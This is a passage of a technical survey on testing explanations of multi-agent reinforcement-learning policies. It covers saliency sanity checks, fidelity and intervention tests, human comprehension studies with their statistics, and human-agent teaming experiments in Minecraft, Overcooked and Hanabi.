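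The result can also depend on the kind of intervention. Suppose robot 3 stops if either its camera or its touch sensor detects rubble, and an explanation mentions only the camera. The robot still stops with the camera off, which counts against the explanation in what researchers call a comprehensiveness test. It also stops with only the camera on, which counts in the explanation's favour in a sufficiency test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that measures of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Developers should decide beforehand whether they are claiming that the camera is necessary or sufficient, and choose the test to match. The reasons that language-model agents give for their actions also need intervention tests.

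### Comparing with an untrained network

Some explanations look convincing but have little to do with what a network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for maps that highlight the parts of an image most relevant to a classifier's output. The researchers replaced the classifiers' weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. With random weights, maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, so these methods could not help debug what the network had learned. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

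Later work found problems with the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the images and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that pure noise passes easily, because two noisy maps do not resemble each other. An accurate map, however, may change little. If a network's early layers ignore the background of a photograph, the background stays irrelevant however much a researcher randomizes the later layers. Binder and colleagues therefore warn against using this test alone to rank or discard methods.

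For game-playing agents, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* found that most of the five methods it tested passed. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps depended little on the network's final layer. That method adds up changes in the scores of all the actions, and counting only the chosen action largely solved the problem. The researchers also hid the whole screen and uncovered pixels in the order of importance given by each map, to see how quickly the network returned to its original choice. No method did well on every version of this test, and random maps sometimes did best. Results depended heavily on whether the hidden pixels were replaced with black or with random noise.

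The same comparison is useful for other tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It collects evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Suppose a probe uses robot 3's activations to tell whether robot 4 passed by, with 85% accuracy. If a probe on an untrained copy of the network reaches 80%, training accounts for only five percentage points of that accuracy. According to the paper, this comparison is a minimal test, because several incompatible explanations may pass it.

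In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of learned route planners, every model passed the randomisation test, but part of one model's saliency came from its architecture rather than its training. Three ways of calculating importance were about equally faithful but highlighted different kinds of information.

As Poupart and colleagues noted, researchers have no true explanation of a trained network to settle such disagreements. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) present a software copy of the Atari 2600 console that reproduces 64 games exactly and serves as a test case with a known answer. Researchers can trace which part of the program produced each pixel and check whether an explanation method finds it. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked the methods, and success on a console would not prove that a method works on a learned policy.

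### The roles designers name and the routing agents learn

Designers often explain how a team of agents behaves by naming each agent's role, but training may not produce the behaviour those names suggest. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tested this in StarCraft battles with three agents: Strike attacks from a distance, Vanguard holds the front line and Support assists. Each agent's network assigns attention weights to its teammates, which control how much information about each teammate influences the agent's choice. Hong calls the pattern of these weights routing, and used the roles to make four predictions about it.

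| Prediction | Result over five training runs |
|---|---|
| Routing is at least twice as concentrated as in an ordinary network | Held: 4.5 times |
| Removing the role labels lowers the win rate by more than 5 percentage points | Held: 14 points |
| Vanguard reacts most to changes in the team's formation | Tied with Support |
| Strike gives more weight to Support than to Vanguard | Held in four of the five runs |

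Some of this evidence is weak. When Hong removed the labels, the agents also began to share one policy, so the labels may not account for the whole 14 points. Strike's average weights were close, at 0.53 for Support and 0.47 for Vanguard. If Strike had no real preference, at least four of the five runs would still favour Support about 19% of the time. However, battles with nine agents a side gave the same result, with four of five runs favouring Support.

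An earlier analysis of three runs had suggested that Strike preferred Vanguard, but the preference disappeared with five runs. When Hong removed a network block that combines information about the teammates before the agent weighs it, Strike gave Vanguard 75% of its weight on average and preferred it in four of five runs. Those teams still won 66% of their battles, compared with 79% for the full design. A reasonably successful team can therefore route information in the opposite way from what its designer expected.

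Attention weights do not prove influence either. Hong blanked out the information about one teammate at a time and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. These changes correlated with the attention weights at 0.66, or 0.98 after rescaling each agent's figures to make them comparable. Developers who call robot 4 "the rescuer" should run the same check on several training runs before they show operators that name.

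### Situations missing from the records

A summary can describe past missions correctly and still mislead people about the next one. Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams contradict no robot's record, but the proof covers only the recorded missions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about copied policies, which are based on the states in the example runs and may fail in new states.

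Rare failures are easy to miss. Gross and colleagues ran their trained teams from 25,000 random starts in each environment and counted a mission as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's average. Failure rates ranged from zero to 5.6%, and in the coin-collecting game they were at most 0.04%. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses 1,500 episodes to summarise agents in a cooperative cooking game. If the failure rate were 0.04%, a sample of that size would contain no failures about 55% of the time. Developers should therefore seek out rare situations, for instance by starting missions where the agents' estimates of the return disagree. They should report fidelity in those situations separately, because averaging it with results from ordinary missions could hide poor fidelity in the rare ones.

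A true statement about the agents can become false when they work with new partners. For example, a robot from another training run may have learned a different convention at the rubble. A change of opponent can also make a statement false. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that a small change in the opponent's policy can completely confuse an agent trained to play Pong. A statement may also not hold for every starting position. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results do not cover drones that start in a cluster or near the edge of the map.

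Some policies also choose partly at random. Suppose that in the same situation, robot 3 starts clearing the rubble 70% of the time and waits 30% of the time. The rule "robot 3 clears the rubble" always matches the network's preferred action, but 30% of the time the robot waits instead. A better explanation gives the probabilities, which developers can check by running that situation many times with different random numbers.

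### The checks in order

1. Apply the explanation method to an untrained copy of the network. If the explanation barely changes, it may reflect the input or the architecture instead of what the agents learned, so don't use it as evidence of learning without an intervention test. Passing proves little.
2. Measure each agent's fidelity on new missions. If it is low, the explanation is wrong about what that agent does, and nobody should use it to predict the agent.
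3. Measure how often the explanations of all the agents are right at once, on single steps and over the length of time the operator has to foresee. If only this check fails, the explanations may still help developers study one agent, but they can't support predictions about the team.
4. Let the simplified policies control the whole team. A large loss of reward means that some mismatches occur where they matter most, or that small errors build up. Find those steps before changing anything else.
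5. Change what the explanation calls important, after writing down the expected result. If the agents behave differently from the prediction, first check for a backup cue and for a situation they never met in training. If neither accounts for the result, remove the stated reason. The explanation may still be usable as a description of ordinary missions.
6. Repeat checks 2, 3 and 5 with rare starts, broken teammates, unfamiliar partners and different random numbers. If the explanation fails in one of these conditions, tell its readers where it stops applying, or build a new one that covers the condition.
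7. Repeat the checks on agents from at least five training runs. If the results differ, the explanation describes one trained team and not the design, so developers must check it again whenever they retrain.

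## Testing whether people understand the agents

Developers have to test people's understanding as well as the explanations themselves, because a correct explanation can still leave people unable to predict what the agents will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 51 people received fully correct explanations of a simulated classifier. Only 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of its decisions, and many of the others did little better than guessing.

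Researchers seldom test whether people understand the agents. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They identified tests with people in 128 of these, or 0.7%. The search missed any tests mentioned only in the body of a paper, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Such tests are more common in reinforcement learning. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found user studies in 16 of 74 papers.

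### Designing the test

Participants should resemble the people who will do the job. Suh and colleagues found that many studies recruited college students, although the tools were meant for people such as pilots or doctors. Other studies relied on two or three experts. For the sample requirement about rescue robots, developers should test people who will supervise such robots, after giving them the same hour of training that real operators will get.

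The test also needs situations that participants have not seen. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* gave each person 20 practice cases, showing the right answer after each one, and then 20 new cases without answers. For the robots, the test cases should come from separate missions, because someone who practised on the first half of a mission may guess how it ends. If the developers redesign the display after seeing the results, they need new missions for the next test, because they may have tuned the display only to the old ones.

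Some participants should receive no explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* had no such group, so it can't show whether people who did badly with inaccurate explanations were misled by them or just learned nothing from them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations of an agent's failures and 33 to receive none, and tested how well each group recognised the causes.

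Another group should receive a simple alternative, because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim an American state pension in a series of invented cases. During practice, everyone saw the right answers. One group also received useful explanations, another received explanations that added no information, and the third received none. Nobody had help in the test that followed.

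People who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received empty ones, yet the two groups were equally satisfied. Compared with no explanation, useful explanations led to significantly higher bonus payments for accuracy, but the difference in average error fell just short of significance. Comparing only the useful and empty explanations would have made the evidence for useful explanations look stronger than it was.

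For the robots, the simple alternative could be a few recorded missions or one sentence, such as "a robot that stops at the rubble usually gets a partner". If operators do as well with that sentence as with a more elaborate explanation, the developers can't credit the elaborate one for the operators' success. The operators might still do well enough for the robots to be released, because the requirement only concerns what operators can do, however they learned it.

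Another design tests the same people twice. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants guess a language model's answer to a question, first without an explanation and then with one, and rate their confidence both times. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but some may improve just because they see the question twice. Participants are also told to guess what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. Operators predicting a robot's behaviour need the same instruction, because otherwise they may describe what a sensible robot would do.

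### Choosing the task

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) points out that every test assumes some idea of what understanding is. A satisfaction survey treats it as a feeling, and a prediction test treats it as an ability to foresee behaviour. A person can have one without the other, and can also predict behaviour without knowing what determines it. Of the 23 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* who accurately predicted a classifier's decisions, only 12 could name the pattern that determined them. Nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. An operator may need only to predict what the agents will do, but a developer who has to change them needs to know the pattern behind their behaviour.

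*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several possible tasks. The table applies some of them to the rescue robots and adds others from the studies described here.

| Task | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will robot 3 keep waiting or start work? | May be easy to guess, and covers only a moment of a long mission |
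| Predict the team's next job | What will robots 1 and 2 do after the fire is out? | Someone has to decide what counts as a job |
| Identify the goal | Did training reward this team for speed or for rescues? | Requires several teams trained with different rewards |
| Say what would change an action | What would make robot 3 leave the rubble? | Finding the smallest sufficient change can take a lot of computation |
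| Judge whether a plan is safe | Do these rules keep robots off the stairs while the crew goes up? | People have to consider every case the rules allow |
| Spot a faulty agent | Does this team contain a robot that never gives up? | The test must include sound teams, or "yes" is always right |

A question can't test understanding if the explanation gives away the answer. If an explanation announces robot 3's next action, the question could be about the team's next job instead. Gyevnar and Towers say response time is easy to record but very noisy. For operators, it is simpler to set a deadline and count late answers as wrong.

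*Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that a person's prediction can match the AI's actual output or the output that the explanation implies. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, people watched a two-agent rescue team and had to give an agent's next move "according to the explanation". This tests whether they understand the explanation, which may be wrong about the agent. Developers should score predictions both ways. If operators' predictions match the explanation 95% of the time but the robots' actions only 75% of the time, the operators have understood the explanation, but it doesn't describe the robots accurately. If the predictions match neither, developers should first look at how they present the explanation.

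Finding faults is a more suitable test for developers than predicting single actions. Rachum and colleagues describe an earlier study of an agent that played the video game *Space Invaders* without being able to see its own ship. Explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a way to search for behaviour through drop-down menus, for example to find a frog crossing a river without turning back. Rachum and colleagues report that such searches helped people identify faulty behaviour.

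Rachum and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps a developer repair an agent. They would damage the agent in a known way, for example by training it with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so that it settles for small treasures nearby. A language model playing the developer would then try to repair the agent, with an explanation tool in some runs and without one in others. The score would be the repaired agent's performance. The proposal has no results so far, and a tool that helps a language model may not help a person.

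### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward:

- One point for every dot eaten.
- One point for every energy pill, and one for every ghost eaten while the pill's effect lasts.
- Half a point for every step survived.
- Minus half a point for every step survived, which rewards losing a life quickly.

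The 100 participants were recruited online. For each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, so each kind received 400 answers. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale after each answer, and when they had finished with each kind of explanation, they rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

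The third and fourth columns of the table combine the answers "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
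| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Only the video did clearly better than that for all four goals, and participants still chose wrongly with it almost half the time. The reward chart came second mostly because of one goal, losing a life. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and half of them did. Accuracy with the chart was about 30% across the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

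People's ratings of understanding did not match their accuracy. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, though their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. They rated the reward chart lowest, though it came second in accuracy. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, but with the sentence, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time.

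*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found a similar pattern. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, but in most cases hardly at all when the explanations were less correct. Developers can use ratings to find out whether people like a display, but not whether they understand the agents.

The goal-identification study has weaknesses that a release test should avoid. It had no group without explanations, so its results don't show how often people would have identified the goal from the game image alone. It also asked only four questions per explanation, which is too few to judge any individual. Someone who guesses all four answers has a 68% chance of getting at least one right, and 72 people got at least one right with the sentence and 67 with the saliency map. Towers and colleagues say they would now ask more questions,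 describe the explanations better and check throughout that participants were paying attention.

The task also favoured explanations that covered more than the next action. Two of the four did not, and they might do better on a different question. Still, the most successful explanation just showed the agent playing, so recorded behaviour is a strong baseline for any new method. It may be weaker for teams, since viewers in an earlier study of robot teams learned less from an animation than from a chart.

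### Judging whether rules guarantee success

A developer reading a set of rules for the robots may need to decide whether every plan the rules allow is safe. Siu and colleagues tested this skill in their capture-the-flag study. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually be true within a given time. The 62 participants judged whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or ruled out every plan.

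Each person judged 30 cases. Their average accuracy was 45%, above the 33% expected from guessing. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so the average participant would have scored higher, about 50%, by always approving them.

Participants tended to err towards approval. They were right more often than not when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan. Mistaken approval is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety check because it lets faults through.

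Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Developers should therefore not accept an expert's assurance in place of a test.

Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) did test students and researchers on a related logic. They began after hearing a talk in which nobody in the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed some of the answers and found that people were again worse at recognising cases that broke a rule.

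Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Siu, tried a remedy in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. The 55 participants again judged whether rules guaranteed a win, this time choosing between two answers. Two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before approving them, or one losing route before rejecting them. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes obeyed the rules.

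| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although drawing routes took almost twice as long. With about 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 15 percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't a clear improvement on the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers would give 50% on average. Confidence still did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

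The remedy may have encouraged the wrong kind of search, because finding three winning routes gives little evidence about whether a losing one exists. One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find unusual cases and show them to people. A developer could similarly use a simulator to search for missions in which the robots obey every rule but still block the stairs.

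The study also left out eight people who had given up on the task. Excluding them is reasonable when researchers want to compare teaching methods, but a release test should count such people as failures, because an operator who finds the display too confusing to use can't supervise the robots.

### Deciding whether people have passed

Suppose 75 operators each answer one question about whether a partner will come, and 60 are right. Their accuracy is 80%, but another 75 operators might do better or worse. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

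[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 75, the interval runs from about 70% to 88%. If the threshold is 75%, this result does not show whether the operators meet it, because the interval includes values above and below 75%. A true accuracy of 72%, for example, could easily have produced the same result.

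Under a strict rule, the operators pass only if the whole interval lies above the threshold. With 75 answers, they need at least 64 correct, or 85%. Operators whose true accuracy is 80% would usually fail such a small test. To give them an 80% chance of passing, the developers would need about 560 answers.

It is tempting to collect those answers by asking fewer people more questions. But if one operator has misunderstood the display, she may get all her questions wrong for the same reason, so ten answers from her tell the developers less than one answer each from ten people. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by

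1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same person.

The results of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* give an idea of how large *ρ* can be. With fully correct explanations, the 51 participants answered 20 questions each and averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points between people. That implies a *ρ* of about 0.22, so their 1,020 answers provide only as much information as about 195 independent ones. Treating every answer as independent would give an interval from 66% to 72%, but allowing for *ρ* widens it to about 62% to 76%.

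If the 60 correct answers out of 75 came from 15 operators who answered five questions each, the same correlation would make the 75 answers worth only about 40 independent ones. The interval would then widen to between 65% and 90%. The simplest safeguard is to calculate one score per person and base the interval on those scores. Siu and colleagues similarly averaged each participant's confidence ratings so that everyone counted equally. The test also needs a range of missions, because correct answers from 75 people about one easy mission show only that they understand that mission.

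The sample requirement is harder to test because it sets a standard for each operator. Suppose an operator sees 20 stops where a partner comes and 20 where none does, and must judge at least 18 of each correctly. If her true accuracy is exactly 90%, she has a 68% chance of passing each half and a 46% chance of passing both. Lowering the mark to 17 raises her chance of passing both to 75%, but it also raises the chance for an operator with 80% accuracy from 4% to 17%. More questions per person would reduce both kinds of mistake.

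Developers should set the pass mark, the number of participants and the reasons for excluding participants before they see any results. They should also decide how large a difference matters, because finding no significant difference does not show that two explanations are equally good. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people averaged 6.6 percentage points less with explanations that were 85% correct than with fully correct ones. The interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of 10 points would matter, so they reported the comparison as inconclusive.

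### Scoring confidence

An operator who is unsure can look again or ask a colleague, but one who is sure and wrong will probably do neither. A test should therefore measure calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they are right. Asking for a percentage is better than asking for a label such as "confident", which is hard to score because it has no agreed numerical value. For a yes-or-no question, 50% means a guess and 100% means certainty.

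Suppose the 75 operators gave their answers with three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 55% | 15 | 11 | 73% |

The rows show that the operators were overconfident when they felt sure and underconfident when they felt unsure. The two errors almost cancelled out, so average confidence (82%) was close to accuracy (80%) even though the operators were not well calibrated.

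The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration in one number:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Here *cᵢ* is the stated confidence in answer *i*, between 0 and 1, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while one given with 55% confidence adds 0.30. The operators scored 0.169, slightly worse than the 0.160 they would have scored if they had given the same answers but stated 80% confidence every time. This is because their stated confidence exaggerated the difference between their sure and unsure answers.

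The first row matters most for the release decision. Operators felt almost certain about 40 answers, but six were wrong, compared with the two or so expected at 95% confidence. Developers could set a separate limit on such errors and check whether they cluster in particular situations, such as missions with a broken teammate. Developers still need an accuracy threshold, because an operator who guesses every time and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

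## Testing whether explanations help people work with agents

People taking a comprehension test usually have nothing else to do, but an operator has to read an explanation while the robots keep moving, and she can't watch the map as she reads. An explanation can therefore improve her answers to questions and still make her worse at her job. For teamwork, Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring the score on the shared task, how often partners get in each other's way, and the time taken.

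### Status messages and decision trees in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested comprehension and teamwork with the same agent, a character in the building game Minecraft that gathered materials and made parts while a person built a house. The researchers wrote two small decision trees by hand to control the agent. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's action. People saw either no explanation, a short status message giving the trees' current outputs, or the trees themselves with the active branch highlighted.

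In the comprehension study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation, and the game stopped every two minutes for questions. Explanations made no significant difference to answers about what was happening, probably because people could already see both players' views. Status messages and trees both improved answers about how the agent made decisions, but only the trees improved predictions of what it would do next.

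In the teamwork study, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the agent as fast as they could, once with each kind of explanation. The researchers grouped them by how quickly they had built the house alone. The 13 slower players, whom they called novices, finished significantly faster with status messages than with the trees or no explanation. The 17 experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one that chose the agent's actions.

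The trees did best in the comprehension study, but neither novices nor experts built faster with them. A developer who had run only the comprehension study would have chosen the wrong display. Asking people for their opinions would not have helped, because both groups rated the agent with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. The opposite effects on novices and experts need confirmation, since the researchers separated the two groups only after noticing two clusters in the building times.

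### Letting people edit the policy

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they can change the agent's policy as well as read it. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but mixed-ingredient soups scored more and were easier to make together.

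Each of five groups had ten people:

- The first group could edit the agent's decision tree between rounds.
- The second saw the tree after the agent had retrained for five minutes using the previous round.
- The third saw a tree that never changed.
- The fourth played with that same tree but never saw it.
- The fifth played with a neural network trained with a varied set of partners.

The trees, which were learned by reward, were easy to read because they had only two or three end points, but seeing the tree gave people no measurable advantage over playing with it without seeing it. In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who only saw it. The network outscored all four tree groups in the first kitchen, and all but the editing group in the second.

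The network had started out stronger than the tree, scoring 403 points to 315 in simulations of the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second, so its success does not show that unreadable policies make better partners. A simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients scored 408 in the second kitchen, and none of the groups scored close to that. The learned agents had mostly found ways to work alongside a partner without depending on one.

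Editing also suited some people much better than others. Those who already knew decision trees improved more in the second kitchen, and usability ratings for the editing tool varied widely, averaging 58 out of 100. An operator has no time to edit a tree during a mission, but between missions she could propose changes for developers to test before the robots use them.

### Live explanations from a hierarchical policy

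A hierarchical policy makes each decision in two stages. A manager chooses a subtask, such as "place an onion in the pot", and a worker chooses the movements that carry it out. Because the subtask has a name and determines what the worker does, software can show it to a person as a live explanation, without using a second model to interpret the policy.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried this in Overcooked with a learned manager that had twelve subtasks. In a pilot with eight students, a constant stream of messages was overwhelming. The final system therefore produced a message only when the person was in the agent's way, the subtask was essential to finishing a soup, the agent had travelled a set distance since the last message, or the subtask had changed. Messages were at least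 six seconds apart.

In the main experiment, 38 people each played four 80-second games. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw messages at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same messages spoken.

| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

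The only statistically significant difference was that people who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent than people in either of the other groups. The two groups with explanations averaged 11 points less than the group without. The reported figures give a 95% interval from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit for players like these is unlikely, but a substantial loss is possible.

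Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, since scores rose more quickly in the groups that received them. But those groups also started lower. Straight lines through the average scores rise from about 100 to 128 points with explanations, and from about 118 to 132 without them. Much of the faster improvement may therefore have been recovery from a poor start, as people got used to the explanations.

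### Strong agents as partners in Hanabi

The Hanabi experiments gave people no explanations of the agents, so they show how people respond when they have to work out a partner's habits from its moves. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected scores that other researchers had published. One rule-based agent averaged 12.6 points with a copy of itself and 15.0 with people. The Other-Play agent, which had trained with randomly relabelled card colours, averaged 24.1 with a copy of itself and 15.8 with people. Other-Play therefore led by 11.5 points when the agents played with copies of themselves, but by less than one point when they played with people, though the test conditions varied.

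The researchers then had 29 people play three games with Other-Play, a learned agent, and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question, including those about trust. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found Other-Play unpredictable and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

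Developers would find it useful to predict such reactions without recruiting people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight agents and rate them as teammates. The table shows how closely some of the study's measures correlated with the ratings when an agent that moved at random was excluded.

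| Measure | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|
| How closely the agent's moves and its partner's responses are linked | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Score in the games with people | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with a pool of unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |

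No measure predicted the ratings well, since even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Most of the measures also have only one value per agent, so their correlations depend on differences among just seven agents, however many people rated them. People rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly this time, which weakens the earlier evidence that people prefer the rule-based agent.

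The clearest pattern was in moves that looked like mistakes to participants, who could press a button whenever their partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent should have known the card would fail. Siu and colleagues point out that a good move can also look irrational to someone who can't see far enough ahead. They suggest training agents to avoid such moves, or telling people beforehand that agents may make them and why.

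*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires on how people experience a partner. One covers how cooperative the partner seemed, for example whether it made its aims clear. The other covers whether the pair felt like a team and what each partner contributed. In one study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On scales from 1 to 6, the average cooperativity rating was 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. The average teaming ratings, in the same order, were 4.5, 4.3 and 3.3.

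The learned agent was an unusually poor candidate because it had trained with only that one rule-based agent. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most agents of this kind play well only with partners they trained with. Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether higher ratings go with better results. Students rated their own contribution about equally high with all three partners, so those ratings revealed little about the partnership.

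### What the mixed results mean for an operator's display

In these experiments, one person played beside one agent, which is more like the fire crew's position than an operator's supervising four robots. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an earlier study closer to the operator's job, in which more transparent AI assistants improved trust and performance in managing unmanned vehicles. So a display can help, and the possible reasons for the disappointing results suggest how to design one.

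Some of the studies were too small to detect moderate effects. Fernandes and Sardinha would have needed about 60 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a score difference as large as the one they observed. The 2024 Overcooked study had groups of ten, which could reliably reveal only very large differences. But small samples do not explain the significant harm to Minecraft experts or to the bond with the speaking agent. If developers find no significant effect in a small test of a display, the display may still be harmful.

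Another possible reason is that the agent announced intentions and then dropped them. In the 2026 Overcooked study, the manager chose a subtask again at every step of a game that ran at ten frames per second, so it could make about 40 new choices during the four seconds a text message stayed on screen. One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one action and then doing another. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made these contradictions harder to ignore, which damaged the bond. This is plausible but untested. The voice came from each participant's own browser, and an unnatural voice might have had the same effect. A better test would use the same voice with an agent that finishes each subtask before choosing another.

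Developers can measure how often the rescue robots carry out an announced action. Suppose the display shows robot 2 heading for the rubble in 1,000 simulated cases, and the robot arrives in 700 of them. The display should then read "70% likely to arrive" instead of "on its way". Developers could also make the policy keep each choice for several steps, as Fernandes and Sardinha propose, though the robots might then react more slowly to a new fire.

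Reading the information may also have distracted people more than it helped them. Paleja and colleagues suggest this explanation for the Minecraft experts, and it fits the finding that the experts were slower when they had more information. However, the evidence is indirect. Paleja and colleagues did not report a significant difference in workload ratings, and Fernandes and Sardinha found none. People rated their workload after playing, so the ratings may have missed brief distractions.

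If each of four robots reported its job every ten seconds, the operator would receive 120 messages in a five-minute mission. A display could instead explain a robot's behaviour only when she is about to act on a misunderstanding, for example by redirecting robot 3 while its partner is on the way. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) supports this approach. In a virtual cooking task, its robot improved efficiency by giving explanations when the person departed from the best plan.

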